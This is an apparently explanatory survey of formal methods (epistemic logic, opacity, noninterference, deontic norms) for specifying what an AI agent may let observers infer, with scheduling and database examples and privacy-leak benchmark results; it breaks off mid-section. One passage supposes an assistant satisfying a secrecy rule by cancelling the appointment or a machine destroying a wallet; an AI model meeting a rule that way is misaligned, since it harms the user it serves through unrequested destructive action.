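# Formal Specification of What an AI Agent May Let Others Come to Know

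## Rules about knowledge and rules about actions

An AI agent that works on someone's behalf usually holds facts about that person that others should not learn. It can reveal such a fact without stating it, because the people and programs it deals with draw inferences from its replies, its actions and sometimes its silence. Formal specification here means stating mathematically what a given observer may, must or must not come to know, so that a person or a program can check whether the agent complies. Such a rule is called a knowledge constraint, and the observer is the party whose knowledge it limits, such as a colleague, a website or another company's agent. The agent's policy is the rule, written by hand or learned from data, by which it chooses what to do.

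Three fields supply tools for specifying what an agent may let others come to know. Dynamic epistemic logic, a branch of philosophical logic, can be used to compute how a message changes what each party knows. Opacity comes from the control theory of systems that move between states in discrete steps. It is the property that an observer can never be certain that a secret holds, and engineers have algorithms that check it over everything a system might do. Noninterference, from computer security, is the property that changing secret inputs doesn't change what an observer sees, so one can look for leaks by comparing executions that differ only in their secret inputs.

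### Banning the statement and banning the knowledge

The obvious way to protect a fact is to forbid the agent to state it. Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2011), in *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance*, compare this with a rule that the recipient must not know the fact. An action rule, such as "do not send the address", has a large practical advantage because a programmer can enforce it with a filter that blocks forbidden outgoing messages.

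It is hard to decide which messages to forbid. A sender who transmits the street, the house number and the town in separate messages has never sent the whole address, yet the recipient has it. In another example, a web server keeps a log of the sites that each user visited, and the operator anonymises it by replacing names with numbers. One table links users to numbers and another links numbers to sites. Either table is harmless alone, but anyone who holds both can work out who visited what. Rules about actions can prevent this by forbidding the operator to send the second table after the first, or the first after the second. That takes two rules, and releasing the function that turned names into numbers would defeat them both. Somebody may also find a way to reconstruct the log that the author of the rules never thought of.

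In this case, the knowledge constraint is that the recipient may know either table but must not know which user visited which site. This is shorter and easier to understand than a rule about actions, and it covers sequences of messages that nobody foresaw. However, it does not specify which messages the agent may send. A program has to derive those, and they change during the conversation, since sending one table makes the other forbidden. Aucher and colleagues built a logic for that derivation. The agent therefore still needs a filter, backed by a reasoner that tracks what the recipient has already learned.

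A refusal can reveal information that its words do not state. Suppose someone asks whether a certain person is a secret agent and hears "I cannot tell you". If the person were not an agent, the answer would have been "no", so the listener can infer that the person is one. In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert study the same problem for a database with a censor that withholds dangerous answers. They assume that the user knows both the list of secrets and the censor's algorithm, so a censor that refused only when the true answer would expose a secret would expose it by refusing. Their censor therefore also withholds some harmless answers, so that every refusal has more than one possible explanation.

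Current language models leak in this way during routine tasks. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer everyday messages about hotels, meals and travel. Each model's memory held records pointing to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, that it did not need to disclose to do the task. The team checked for outright disclosure by searching the replies for the attribute's name and its variants, much as an outgoing filter would. They checked for inference by giving the incoming message and the reply to a separate model and having it guess the attribute. One reply never mentioned diabetes but asked the hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

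When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol did not name the attribute in any of the five replies sampled per case. The guesser still had the attribute among its top three guesses in 25.2% of cases, after correction for lucky guesses, whose rate the team measured on replies written without the sensitive records. Without the instruction, the model named the attribute in 10.3% of cases and the guesser found it in 40.8%. The instruction therefore eliminated the explicit statements and a little over a third of the inferences. Under the same instruction, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the attribute in less than 1% of cases, and the guesser found it in about 16%.

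### A scheduling assistant with two policies

A smaller case makes the mechanism easier to follow. A colleague asks someone's scheduling assistant about Thursday at ten. The slot holds a medical appointment, a work meeting or nothing. The colleague may learn whether the slot is free but must not learn that it is medical. The assistant could follow either of two policies:

| Thursday at ten | Probability | Reply under policy A | Reply under policy B |
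|---|---|---|---|
| Medical appointment | 0.1 | "busy" | "busy" |
| Work meeting | 0.5 | "busy" | "busy, but I can move it" |
| Free | 0.4 | "free" | "free" |

Policy B is more helpful, and a developer might well prefer it. But a colleague who knows how the assistant works and gets a plain "busy" can conclude that the slot is medical, since the assistant would have offered to move a work meeting. No reply mentions medicine, and the word "busy" is the same under both policies, so a filter that inspects the text has no basis for blocking it under one policy and passing it under the other.

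The task is realistic. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on it, with five assistants that each manage a private calendar of 16 slots and arrange meetings by exchanging messages. The assistants may have to reveal when their users are available, but never why a slot is taken. They can also move existing commitments to make room, with a penalty that varies by commitment, so a good assistant has reason to make an offer like the one in policy B.

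### Runs, points and what it means to know

Explaining exactly what went wrong under policy B requires a definition of knowing. In logic, someone is usually said to know something if it is true in every situation they cannot rule out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear her yard but not see it. The hen in it clucks constantly, and a dog, if there is one, never barks, so Zoe cannot tell whether the yard has a hen and a dog or only a hen. She knows that there is a hen because there is one in both situations, but she does not know whether there is a dog because there is one in only one of them.

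Halpern and O'Neill, in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, apply this idea to systems that change over time, and their model can serve as a common basis for all three tools. At any moment, each agent is in a local state, which contains all the information it can access, including messages sent and received, prior information, and perhaps a clock reading. A global state (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ) lists the local states of all n agents together with the state sₑ of the environment, which covers everything relevant that is in no agent's local state. A run r is a function from times to global states that describes one complete possible history. A point (r, m) is a run r together with a time m, and rᵢ(m) is agent i's local state at that point. A system is a set of runs.

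Two points are indistinguishable for agent i when i has the same local state at both. Knowledge follows directly:

> Kᵢφ is true at (r, m) exactly when φ is true at every point (r′, m′) with r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m).

In the scheduling example there are three runs, one for each thing the slot may hold. At time 0 the colleague has asked, and at time 1 the reply has arrived. Suppose the slot is medical. Under policy A, the colleague's local state at time 1 contains the reply "busy" and is the same in the medical and work runs. The slot is taken in both runs, so the colleague knows that it is not free, but does not know that it is medical. Under policy B, the work run produces a different reply, so only the medical run matches the colleague's local state, and K(medical) is true.

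The definition makes the observer an ideal reasoner who draws every logical consequence of what she has seen, which no real colleague does. It also counts only certainty as knowledge. Under policy A, the reply "busy" raises the probability of a medical appointment from 0.1 to 0.1/0.6, or one in six, but the constraint "must not know" still holds. Most of the successful guesses in *InferPriv* would probably not count as knowledge either, since there are other explanations for a refrigerator. Preventing good guesses therefore requires a stronger constraint than the absence of K.

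Rules about knowledge also require an assumption about memory. An agent has perfect recall if its current local state encodes the whole sequence of local states it has been through. Without this assumption, a recipient who forgets the street before learning the town never knows the full address, so the sender has technically complied. Halpern and O'Neill recommend proving secrecy for observers with perfect recall rather than relying on them to forget. The assumption is realistic for anyone who keeps their email.

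### What a specification has to fix

The rule "The colleague must not learn that the slot is medical" leaves a good deal unspecified. Biskup and Tadros (2010), in *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*, treat what an agent must hide, from whom, how well and when as separate questions. To check an agent against a constraint in the model above, one has to specify the secret, the observer, the observation map, and what the observer knows of the agent's policy.

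The secret has to be an exact proposition, because hiding that a calendar slot is medical is different from hiding whether it is. The first constraint is one-sided. It lets the assistant reply "free", since nobody minds if the colleague learns that there is no medical appointment. The second is two-sided and would stop the assistant from ever saying "free". Biskup and Weibert treat their secrets as one-sided. Their database may disclose that an applicant does not have cancer, but a user must never be able to rule out that the applicant is healthy. Total secrecy is stricter than either constraint, because the observer can rule out no state of the agent. Halpern and O'Neill consider it too strong for almost any imaginable system.

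Each observer has an observation map, which gives what that observer sees of each possible course of events. In the simplest kind, according to Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, the observer sees certain types of event and misses the rest, but what is visible may also depend on earlier events, or arrive late and out of order. Several observers may pool what they see. In *CalBench*, a message can go to one assistant, to the participants in a meeting or to everyone, so the choice of channel determines who sees it. Small changes to the observer or the map can reverse a verdict. For example, if the colleague can also open the team's shared calendar, which lists all work meetings and shows none on Thursday at ten, "busy" gives the appointment away under policy A too.

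The observer's knowledge of the policy is easier to overlook because the definition of K fixes it implicitly. The policy generates the runs, and the observer reasons over exactly those runs. As Biskup and Tadros point out, anyone who uses K therefore assumes that the observer knows the specification of the system. Adding the runs of other possible policies removes this assumption. If the colleague does not know whether the assistant follows policy A or policy B, the system has six runs, and three remain possible after a plain "busy": medical under A, work under A and medical under B. Because a work meeting is still possible, the colleague does not know that the slot is medical, even if the assistant is following B.

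*Hidden Protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) studies situations in which only some listeners know the rule behind a remark. In the 1950s, Kate tells Jane and Ann that she is musical and likes Kathleen Ferrier's voice. Jane, who knows that "musical" is a code word for gay, learns that Kate is gay, while Ann learns something about Kate's taste in music. In control theory, Yin calls the observer's knowledge of the controller one of the most essential aspects of the problem. An observer who knows the controller can rule out innocent explanations for what she sees that the controller would never allow, but an observer who does not know it cannot. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate case, in which the observer does not know the controller at first but overhears its decisions one at a time.

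For a prohibition, the cautious choice is to assume that the observer knows the agent's policy, as Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) do in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*. An observer who is unsure of the policy has to consider every run that an informed observer would, and possibly more, so a fact hidden from the informed observer is hidden from the unsure one too. The assumption is also realistic when the agent is a commercial product, because the colleague may use the same assistant and can find out how it behaves by asking it a few questions.

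### Prohibitions, permissions and duties to inform

A knowledge constraint need not be a ban. Aucher and colleagues write Kᵣ for what the recipient knows, and Pₛ and Oₛ for what is permissible and obligatory for the sender. The scheduling constraint then consists of a prohibition, ¬PₛKᵣ(medical), and a permission for the colleague to know whether the slot is free. A duty to inform has the form OₛKᵣφ. In one of their examples, the recipient has received a list of websites (e), and the sender knows that software from those sites may contain spyware (y). The recipient ought then to know about the risk:

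> y ∧ Kᵣe → OₛKᵣy

A breach can also create duties. If a sender accidentally discloses a classified address, the sender has to make sure the recipient knows that it is classified.

Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, make a related distinction between two rights. A right to know concerns what its holder knows, while a right to privacy concerns the knowledge of everyone else, who bear the corresponding duty. An assistant often faces both at once, for example when a user has a claim to privacy and a colleague has a claim to know that their meeting has been moved.

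Permissions, prohibitions and duties to inform apply differently to an assistant that never answers. It breaks no rule by leaving its permissions unused, and it violates no prohibition as long as its silence does not depend on the secret, but it fails every duty to inform. Silence can also do harm where no duty exists. Zou and colleagues found that assistants that kept quiet to protect privacy could deprive the others of the information they needed to share the burden of rescheduling fairly.

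A specification also needs a default for facts it does not mention. Aucher and colleagues call a set of constraints permissive if everything not forbidden is permissible, and restrictive if everything not expressly permitted is forbidden. Under policy B, when the assistant offers to move a work meeting, the colleague learns that the slot holds a work meeting. On the permissive reading this is allowed, and the policy's only fault is the plain "busy". On the restrictive reading the offer is also a violation, because the constraint lets the colleague learn only whether the slot is free.

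Assuming an ideal reasoner is cautious for prohibitions but too lenient for duties to inform. Under the definition of K, a sender has informed the recipient about the spyware as soon as the risk follows logically from the messages sent, however deeply it is buried in them. To protect real recipients, a constraint would have to require the sender to state the risk plainly, which would make it an action rule.

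## How dynamic epistemic logic models the effect of a message

Defining knowledge in terms of runs requires a complete list of the histories a system could have. Dynamic epistemic logic instead starts from what everyone knows now and computes what they would know after one more message, which is easier in the middle of a conversation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Plaza published the first such logic in 1989. It covered only announcements that everybody hears. Baltag, Moss and Solecki later extended the method to messages that reach only some people.

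### Announcements as deletions

Dynamic epistemic logic starts with a Kripke model M = (W, R, V). W is a set of possible worlds, R contains for each agent i a relation Rᵢ that links the worlds i cannot tell apart, and V specifies which basic facts hold in each world. Knowledge is defined as before, with linked worlds in place of indistinguishable points. Logicians call M an S5 model if each Rᵢ divides W into separate groups of worlds that i cannot tell apart from one another.

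The scheduling example has three worlds: medical, work and free. The assistant can tell them apart, but the colleague (r, for receiver of the replies) cannot, so the model links all three for her.

A public announcement of φ deletes every world where φ is false. The formula [φ!]ψ means that ψ holds after a truthful announcement of φ. It is true at a world if ψ holds there after the deletions. It is also trivially true at a world where φ is false, since nobody could announce φ truthfully there.

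It remains to decide what a reply announces. For a colleague who knows the policy, each reply announces the condition under which the policy gives it:

| Reply | Worlds left under policy A | Worlds left under policy B |
|---|---|---|
| "busy" | medical, work | medical |
| "busy, but I can move it" | (never given) | work |
| "free" | free | free |

In the medical world, [(medical ∨ work)!]¬Kᵣ medical is true, so policy A satisfies the constraint. Policy B violates it because [medical!]¬Kᵣ medical is false there.

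*On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) builds this treatment into a logic. Each world in its models has a description of the observations that could occur there, and an observation deletes the worlds where it could not have occurred. The method also covers sequences of observations. In one example, a traveller knows that traffic lights in France go straight from red to green, while those across the border show amber in between. After seeing green, then amber, then red, she can't tell which country she is in, but if green comes next, she knows that she is in France.

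### Messages that only some people receive

Deleting worlds is too crude when people receive different information. Suppose that a teammate, t, also has no idea what is in the slot. The assistant follows policy A and answers the colleague in a direct message, which the teammate sees arrive but cannot read. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) calls this a semi-private announcement, in which one group learns which of two things is true and everyone else learns only that the group has found out.

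An event model describes such a message much as a Kripke model describes a situation. It lists the events that may be taking place and, for each agent i, a relation Sᵢ that links the events i cannot tell apart. Each event e has a precondition pre(e), which must be true for the event to occur. It may also have postconditions, which change facts, as when the assistant moves a meeting. Here the events are the replies "busy", with the precondition medical ∨ work, and "free", with the precondition free. The colleague can tell them apart, but the teammate cannot.

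The product update combines the two models. Its worlds are pairs of an old world and an event that could occur there:

> W′ = {(w, e) : pre(e) is true at w}
>
> (w, e) R′ᵢ (w′, e′) exactly when w Rᵢ w′ and e Sᵢ e′

Three worlds and two events make six pairs, of which three meet the preconditions: (medical, "busy"), (work, "busy") and (free, "free"). Two pairs stay linked for an agent only if the agent could distinguish neither their worlds nor their events. For the colleague, that leaves one link, between the two "busy" pairs, so she knows that the slot is taken but not why. For the teammate, all three pairs are still linked, so the teammate has learned nothing about the slot. But in every pair the colleague knows whether the slot is free, so Kₜ(Kᵣ free ∨ Kᵣ ¬free), which was false before the message, is now true.

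If the teammate doesn't notice the message, the event model needs a different second event, "nothing happened", which can occur in any world. When the assistant sends "busy", the teammate considers only "nothing happened" possible. The product then has five worlds: two in which the colleague received "busy", and copies of the original three, in which she received nothing. The teammate considers only the copies possible, so she wrongly thinks that the colleague has learned nothing. The teammate's relation no longer links the actual world to itself, so K here stands for belief rather than knowledge.

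### Knowledge about knowledge

Constraints can be nested like the formulas above. "The teammate must not know that the colleague knows whether the slot is free" is written ¬Kₜ(Kᵣ free ∨ Kᵣ ¬free). The unnoticed message satisfies this constraint, but the semi-private message violates it, even though the teammate learns nothing about the calendar. The semi-private message satisfies a narrower constraint, that the teammate must not know that the colleague knows the slot is taken, because the teammate considers it possible that the reply was "free". If she could already see from a shared calendar that the slot was taken, the message would violate this constraint too. Control theorists study constraints of this kind as high-order opacity.

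A list of protected facts cannot express such rules. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann and Bob each hold a red card, and Bob knows both colours. He leaves his card face down and goes out for a moment. When he returns, the model contains two worlds with the same cards, one where Ann has looked at Bob's card and one where she hasn't.

Duties to inform can be nested too, and some are impossible to fulfil. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) models two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. When the first message arrives, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that he knows. If the second general sends a confirmation and it arrives, the first general learns this, but the second doesn't know that the confirmation arrived. Each delivery adds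 one more level of knowledge, but the plan never becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An agent with an unreliable channel therefore cannot meet a duty to create common knowledge, though it can meet a duty to reach any fixed level if enough messages get through.

Statements about knowledge also reveal ordinary facts. In a puzzle that Bolander and colleagues formalise, Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and 6, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Anne says that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill can then rule out 0 and 6 for her, because with either one she would know his number. He already knew that she had 0 or 2, so he now knows that she has 2. When he says that he knows her number, Anne can rule out 3 for him, because with 3 he would still not know whether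 she had 2 or 4. Each now knows the other's number, although neither has mentioned a number.

A true statement can become false when it is announced. Suppose the slot is taken and the assistant tells the colleague, "The slot is taken, and you don't know that it is." If p stands for "the slot is taken", this is p ∧ ¬Kᵣp, which logicians call a Moore sentence. It is true when the assistant says it, but the update deletes the world where the slot is free, so the colleague now knows p and the second half is false. She could never know the sentence, because she would have to know p and also know that she doesn't know p. A specification therefore has to compute the update to determine what the recipient knows after receiving φ, instead of assuming that she knows φ.

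Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, proves that once an agent knows a plain fact, no later message removes that knowledge, as long as messages don't change the facts themselves. A leak of such a fact is therefore permanent in these models, which fits the earlier assumption that observers have perfect recall.

### What checking and planning cost

In model checking, a program determines whether a constraint holds after given messages. In planning, it searches for messages that bring about a desired state of knowledge.

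Model checking for public announcements takes time polynomial in the size of the input. De Haan and van de Pol studied model checking with event models, restricted to S5. With one agent, a single designated event in each update and no postconditions, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. With two agents it is PSPACE-complete, even without postconditions and with only three basic facts. It is then among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The problem remains PSPACE-hard when only semi-private announcements are allowed, again with just two agents and three basic facts.

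These are worst-case results for inputs that may contain long series of updates. The scheduling example has only three worlds and one reply, so these results don't make it hard to check. But unless P equals PSPACE, no general checker can be guaranteed to stay fast as conversations get longer.

Planning is the harder problem. In an example from Bolander and colleagues, a woman has to collect a birthday parcel so that her husband knows she has it and her daughter doesn't. An assistant that must tell one colleague something and keep it from another faces the same kind of problem. In general the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine in every case whether a suitable plan exists. Aucher and Bolander, in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, showed that this holds even for two agents with S5 knowledge and actions that change no facts. The problem is hard because updates can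 keep enlarging the model, as each message between the generals does, so the search may never run out of new states.

One way to locate the boundary is by modal depth, the number of nested K operators. A statement about facts has depth 0, Kₐp has depth 1 and KₐKᵣp has depth 2.

| Depth of preconditions | Postconditions | Can an algorithm always decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | yes (PSPACE-complete) |
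| 0 | depth 0 | yes |
| 0 | depth 1 | no |
| 1 | none | no |
| 1 | depth 0 | no |
| 2 | none | no |

Bolander and colleagues left the fourth row open in 2020. Achilleos settled it by encoding Post's correspondence problem, a standard undecidable puzzle. Given several types of domino with a string of symbols on each half, the puzzle is to determine whether some sequence of them, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top and bottom. In the encoding, some actions add dominoes by lengthening two branches of the Kripke model, and others remove matching symbols from the ends. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

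Achilleos concludes that depth is probably the wrong measure of difficulty, since other restrictions do restore decidability. One is a limit on plan length. For a single agent with S5 knowledge and no postconditions, the problem is NP-complete. Bolander (2017) reports in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* that it is also NP-complete for public and private announcements that concern only facts. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) instead limits how many levels deep the planner reasons about others.

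Separability is the restriction that fits an assistant best. It requires that no two events in the same action can have true preconditions at once. Policy A's replies satisfy it because the policy gives exactly one reply in each world. Every old world then has at most one successor, so the model cannot grow. Separability fails if the policy picks its replies at random and could give either "busy" or a vaguer answer in the same world. It also fails for the unnoticed message, because "nothing happened" was possible in every world.

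### Does everyone know the model?

So far, a single diagram has represented what the colleague knows, what the teammate knows and what each knows about the other. Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026) point out in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs* that this rests on a strong assumption, because the agents can work out one another's beliefs from the diagram only if they all know the diagram and its updates, and know that the others know them too.

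This fits badly with private messages. In the unnoticed-message model, the teammate is certain that nothing happened. But if she knew the model, she would know that it contains an event in which the assistant writes to the colleague without her knowledge, and she would have reason to wonder whether it had occurred. The notation doesn't distinguish worlds that an agent thinks might be actual from worlds that are there only to represent what somebody else believes.

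Schlögl and colleagues respond by giving each agent a private part of the model. Their algorithm takes a description of the beliefs a message should create and constructs an event model that creates them. It changes as few other beliefs as possible and avoids contradictory ones where it can. In their example, three brothers are studying for an exam, and it is common belief that none of them knows the answer. Loki tricks Balder into believing that Thor and Loki have settled on the same answer. An ordinary private message saying this would leave Balder with contradictory beliefs, because he already believes that the others don't know. In the privatized version, separate clusters of worlds represent what Balder believes, what he believes about Thor and what he believes about Loki, and Thor's and Loki's own beliefs don't change.

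The "pointed update" of Schlögl and colleagues also keeps the model small. With ordinary product updates, repeating the unnoticed "busy" message enlarges the scheduling model from three worlds to five, then nine, and to 2,049 after ten messages. Most of these worlds are irrelevant because no chain of links leads to them from the actual world. The pointed update never creates them, so the model stays at five worlds.

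The algorithm accepts only goals that add beliefs, such as "the colleague should believe that the slot is taken." It doesn't accept "the teammate should not know" or a choice between two beliefs. However, Schlögl and colleagues prove that the beliefs of agents whom the goal doesn't target remain unchanged, so the teammate remains ignorant after a message to the colleague.

That guarantee depends on the message going unnoticed, which the update assumes but cannot establish. For prohibitions, the older assumption is often safer. A teammate who knows that the assistant routinely briefs the colleague will suspect a message even if she doesn't see one, and a model in which she is certain that nothing happened leaves out what she can infer. Privatized models are better suited to describing people who are mistaken about one another.

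### Secrets, intentions and unsigned messages

In the formulas so far, a secret is a fact φ that the assistant a knows and another party r doesn't (Kₐφ ∧ ¬Kᵣφ). Recent logics add to this definition in different ways.

Aldini, Fazio and colleagues (2024), in *The Logical Art of Keeping a True Secret*, add the keeper's beliefs and intentions, with B for "believes" and I for "intends to bring about":

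> Sₐᵣφ = Kₐφ ∧ Bₐ¬Kᵣφ ∧ Iₐ(φ ∧ ¬Kᵣφ)

The keeper has no direct access to the other party's mind, so it only has to believe that she is ignorant. The formula can therefore be true even if she already knows the secret. The intention distinguishes keeping a secret from merely failing to mention something. It also covers φ itself, because an agent could otherwise prevent others from knowing φ by making it false. Aldini and colleagues give the example of a machine guarding the key to a Bitcoin wallet, which could ensure that nobody knows the key by destroying the wallet or erasing the only copy. Similarly, an assistant could satisfy the scheduling constraint ¬Kᵣ medical by cancelling the appointment, since nobody can know that a slot is medical if it isn't. A specification for an agent that can change facts should therefore also state which facts it must preserve. The logic is decidable but static,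 so it has no updates for testing whether a particular message would reveal the secret.

The plain formula also counts too many facts as secrets. If only an assistant knows how many emails it sorted this morning, the formula counts that number as a secret. *A Logic of Secrecy on Simplicial Models* (Wang, 2026) builds worlds from the agents' local states and attaches to each local state a list of the facts that the agent holds as secrets. A fact is then secret if the agent knows it and it is on the list. Wang also requires that no other agent knows a listed fact. This makes the logic awkward for stating constraints, because a specification must be able to describe violations, and no model can represent a situation in which another agent has learned a listed secret.

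Sometimes a message's content is public and only its source is secret, as with a whistleblower's post on a message board. In *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025), each world after the post is a pair (s, a), where s is a world from before the post and a is an agent who knew the content in s and could have posted it. Readers cannot tell the possible authors apart, except that each agent knows whether she wrote the post.

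Background knowledge can still expose the author. If only two people know the content, and the one who didn't post it is aware of this, she knows who did. An anonymous post therefore needs at least three people who know the content. An author who wants to be sure of staying hidden also needs three people who know that three people know the content, and so on without end. Ågotnes and colleagues call an announcement safe when all these conditions hold.

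If it is common knowledge that authors post only when it is safe, readers of a post learn its content and also that at least three people already knew that content. They also learn that at least three people knew this. Readers can infer these facts from the author's precaution, just as users who know a censor's algorithm can infer information from a refusal.

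## Deriving which messages are permitted

The updates of dynamic epistemic logic predict what a recipient will know after a message. Combined with rules about what the recipient may know, these updates also determine which messages an agent may send.

### Norms about knowledge

In 1996 Cuppens and Demolombe published a logic of permitted knowledge for confidential databases. Its formulas state whether a user may know that the database treats a certain fact as true. As Aucher and colleagues point out, the logic cannot describe sending a message, so it cannot be used to work out which answers the database may give.

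Cuppens and Demolombe also restricted how obligation and knowledge combine. Li, Aucher and colleagues (2025), in *From Knowledge to Action*, trace the restriction partly to a paradox that Åqvist published in 1967. In the paradox, a guard ought to know that his bank is being robbed. Nobody can know what is false, so there is a robbery in every ideal world where he knows of one. The standard logic of obligation then implies that the bank ought to be robbed.

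Aucher and colleagues avoid the paradox by applying obligation and permission only to statements about the recipient's knowledge. One can write that the guard ought to know of the robbery, but not that the robbery ought to happen. Their knowledge constraints, called epistemic norms, have one of two forms:

> i → Oₛα  or  i → Pₛα

Here i is a condition that mentions no obligations, and α is a statement about what the recipient knows. The earlier rule about spyware, y ∧ Kᵣe → OₛKᵣy, is an epistemic norm.

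The norms are interpreted by adding a second relation, D, to the Kripke model. D links each world to the worlds that are ideal from the sender's point of view, and Oₛα is true at a world if α holds in every world D links it to. Sending a true message removes the recipient's links from the actual world to worlds where the message is false. It doesn't change D, because telling someone a fact doesn't change what she ought to know. A false message has no effect.

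A situation complies with the norms when the recipient's actual knowledge meets every obligation whose condition holds. (The sender's own working rules must also agree with the norms, but sending a message cannot affect that.) The definitions for messages follow:

- A message is permitted if it is true and the situation complies after the sender sends it.
- A message is obligatory if the situation doesn't comply, sending the message restores compliance, and no less informative message would.

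One message is more informative than another for a recipient if she knows that the first implies the second. The condition about less informative messages limits what an agent must tell others. A journal editor who must tell authors that the deadline is the first of June does not also have to tell them that there might be an extension.

Checking whether a particular message is permitted takes little computation by the standards of this field. The time grows roughly with the combined size of the model and the norms, multiplied by the combined size of the formula and the norms. But the model itself can be very large. One that covers every combination of n independent facts has 2ⁿ worlds, which is more than a billion for thirty facts.

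### Weak and strong permission

Li and colleagues instead describe the ideal in terms of epistemic states. An epistemic state is the set of worlds that the recipient considers possible. For each world w, N(w) lists the ideal epistemic states, those that would comply with the constraints if w were the actual world. Each of them contains w, since the recipient cannot correctly rule out the actual world.

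Let X be the recipient's current epistemic state, and let ⟦φ⟧ be the set of worlds in X where φ is true. A public announcement of φ shrinks X to ⟦φ⟧. At world w:

Strong permission, P⁺φ, holds at w when ⟦φ⟧ is in N(w). Weak permission, P⁻φ, holds at w when some Y in N(w) is a subset of ⟦φ⟧. Obligation, O⁻φ, holds at w when φ is true at w and every Y in N(w) that is a subset of X is also a subset of ⟦φ⟧.

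A message φ is strongly permitted if sending it alone leaves the recipient in an ideal state. It is weakly permitted if the sender could still reach an ideal state by adding information. It is obligatory if the recipient knows φ in every ideal state that the sender can still reach.

In an example from the same paper, Alice buys a plane ticket. The airline must learn her name and either her phone number or her email address, while her meal requirement is optional.

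| Message | Weakly permitted | Strongly permitted | Obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | yes | no | yes |
| Meal requirement | yes | no | no |
| Name and phone number | yes | yes | no |
| Name, after she has sent her email address | yes | yes | yes |

Under the 2011 definition, "name and phone number" and "name and email address" would both be obligatory, even though either one would satisfy the airline, because each restores compliance and would fail to do so if any part were removed. Under the new definition, neither message is obligatory. Alice must give her name and at least one of the two contact details, but she can choose which.

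Strong and weak permission differ whenever partial information is worse than none. In many countries a pharmacist may not advertise an over-the-counter medicine without mentioning its side effects. The full advertisement is strongly permitted, but the name of the medicine alone is only weakly permitted. Likewise, under the spyware norm a sender may not send the list of risky websites alone but may send it with the warning. Aucher and colleagues left open whether the list might be acceptable if the warning followed in a second message, a possibility that weak permission expresses. An agent that may be interrupted after any message should therefore test for strong permission, and rely on weak permission only when something guarantees the follow-up.

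Li and colleagues give complete sets of axioms for their logic and for its extension with announcements. In 2025 they did not know whether either logic is decidable, that is, whether an algorithm can always determine if a formula is valid. One can still check a particular finite model, as in the next example.

### How a harmless message becomes forbidden

In the earlier website log example, the server may send Bob the list of visited sites (s), in which numbers replace people's names. Nothing forbids Bob from having the hash function (h), which turned the names into numbers, but he must not learn who visited which site (v). He could work that out from the list and the function together, so s ∧ h → v.

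Three facts give eight worlds. Each world's name lists the facts true in it, so shv is the actual world, where all three are true, and ∅ is the world where none is. Bob knows that s ∧ h → v, which rules out the world sh. The ideal epistemic states at shv are those that contain shv and at least one world where v is false, so that Bob doesn't know v.

| What the server has sent | Worlds Bob considers possible | Does Bob know v? |
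|---|---|---|
| Nothing | shv, sv, hv, v, s, h, ∅ | no |
| The list | shv, sv, s | no |
| The hash function | shv, hv, h | no |
| Both | shv | yes |

At the start, both the list and the function are strongly permitted, since either leaves Bob with a world where v is false. Suppose the server sends the list. Of Bob's three remaining worlds, only shv has h true, so announcing h would leave him with {shv}. That set isn't ideal, and neither is any subset of it that contains the actual world. No further message could therefore lead to an ideal set, so the function is no longer even weakly permitted. This prohibition follows from the constraint on v and what Bob already has, without a separate rule against releasing hash functions.

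If the server sends the function first, the list becomes forbidden instead. Each message is permitted separately, but their conjunction is not:

> P⁺s ∧ P⁺h ∧ ¬P⁻(s ∧ h)

Security engineers call this kind of arrangement, in which a user may see either of two files but not both, a Chinese wall. A list of approved messages therefore goes out of date as soon as the agent sends one of them. Sending a message is also a choice, which the agent may make without noticing. Once the server answers a trivial request for the function, it can no longer send Bob the list, which he could have used to configure a firewall.

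Permission carries over from a message to its parts in ordinary cases. Aucher and colleagues prove that if a situation complies with the norms and a message is permitted, any less informative true message is permitted too. For example, a sender that may disclose a full name may also disclose the surname. The proof assumes that the norms' conditions mention only facts and that each norm concerns a single piece of factual knowledge. The spyware norm falls outside this result because its condition mentions what the recipient knows.

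### Refusals that answer the question

In the secret-agent example, the reply "I cannot tell you" gave the secret away. Aucher and colleagues respond with a norm about norms. If p stands for "this person is an agent", the recipient must not know p, and she must not know that she may not know it:

> ¬PₛKᵣp and ¬PₛKᵣ¬PₛKᵣp

The second norm makes the refusal a forbidden message. This norm has to be added separately because, in their main logic, the recipient doesn't learn p when the sender announces that the recipient is not permitted to know it. An extension allows that inference by adding the principle that whatever the recipient is not permitted to know is true. The principle conflicts with the extension's other rules. Since nobody can know a falsehood, those rules imply that knowing one is never permitted, and the principle would then make the falsehood true.

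The semantics of Li and colleagues gives a better account of the leak. Let a be the world where the person is an agent and b the world where the person isn't. The recipient considers both possible. The secret is one-sided, so she may learn that the person is not an agent:

> N(a) = {{a, b}}  N(b) = {{b}, {a, b}}

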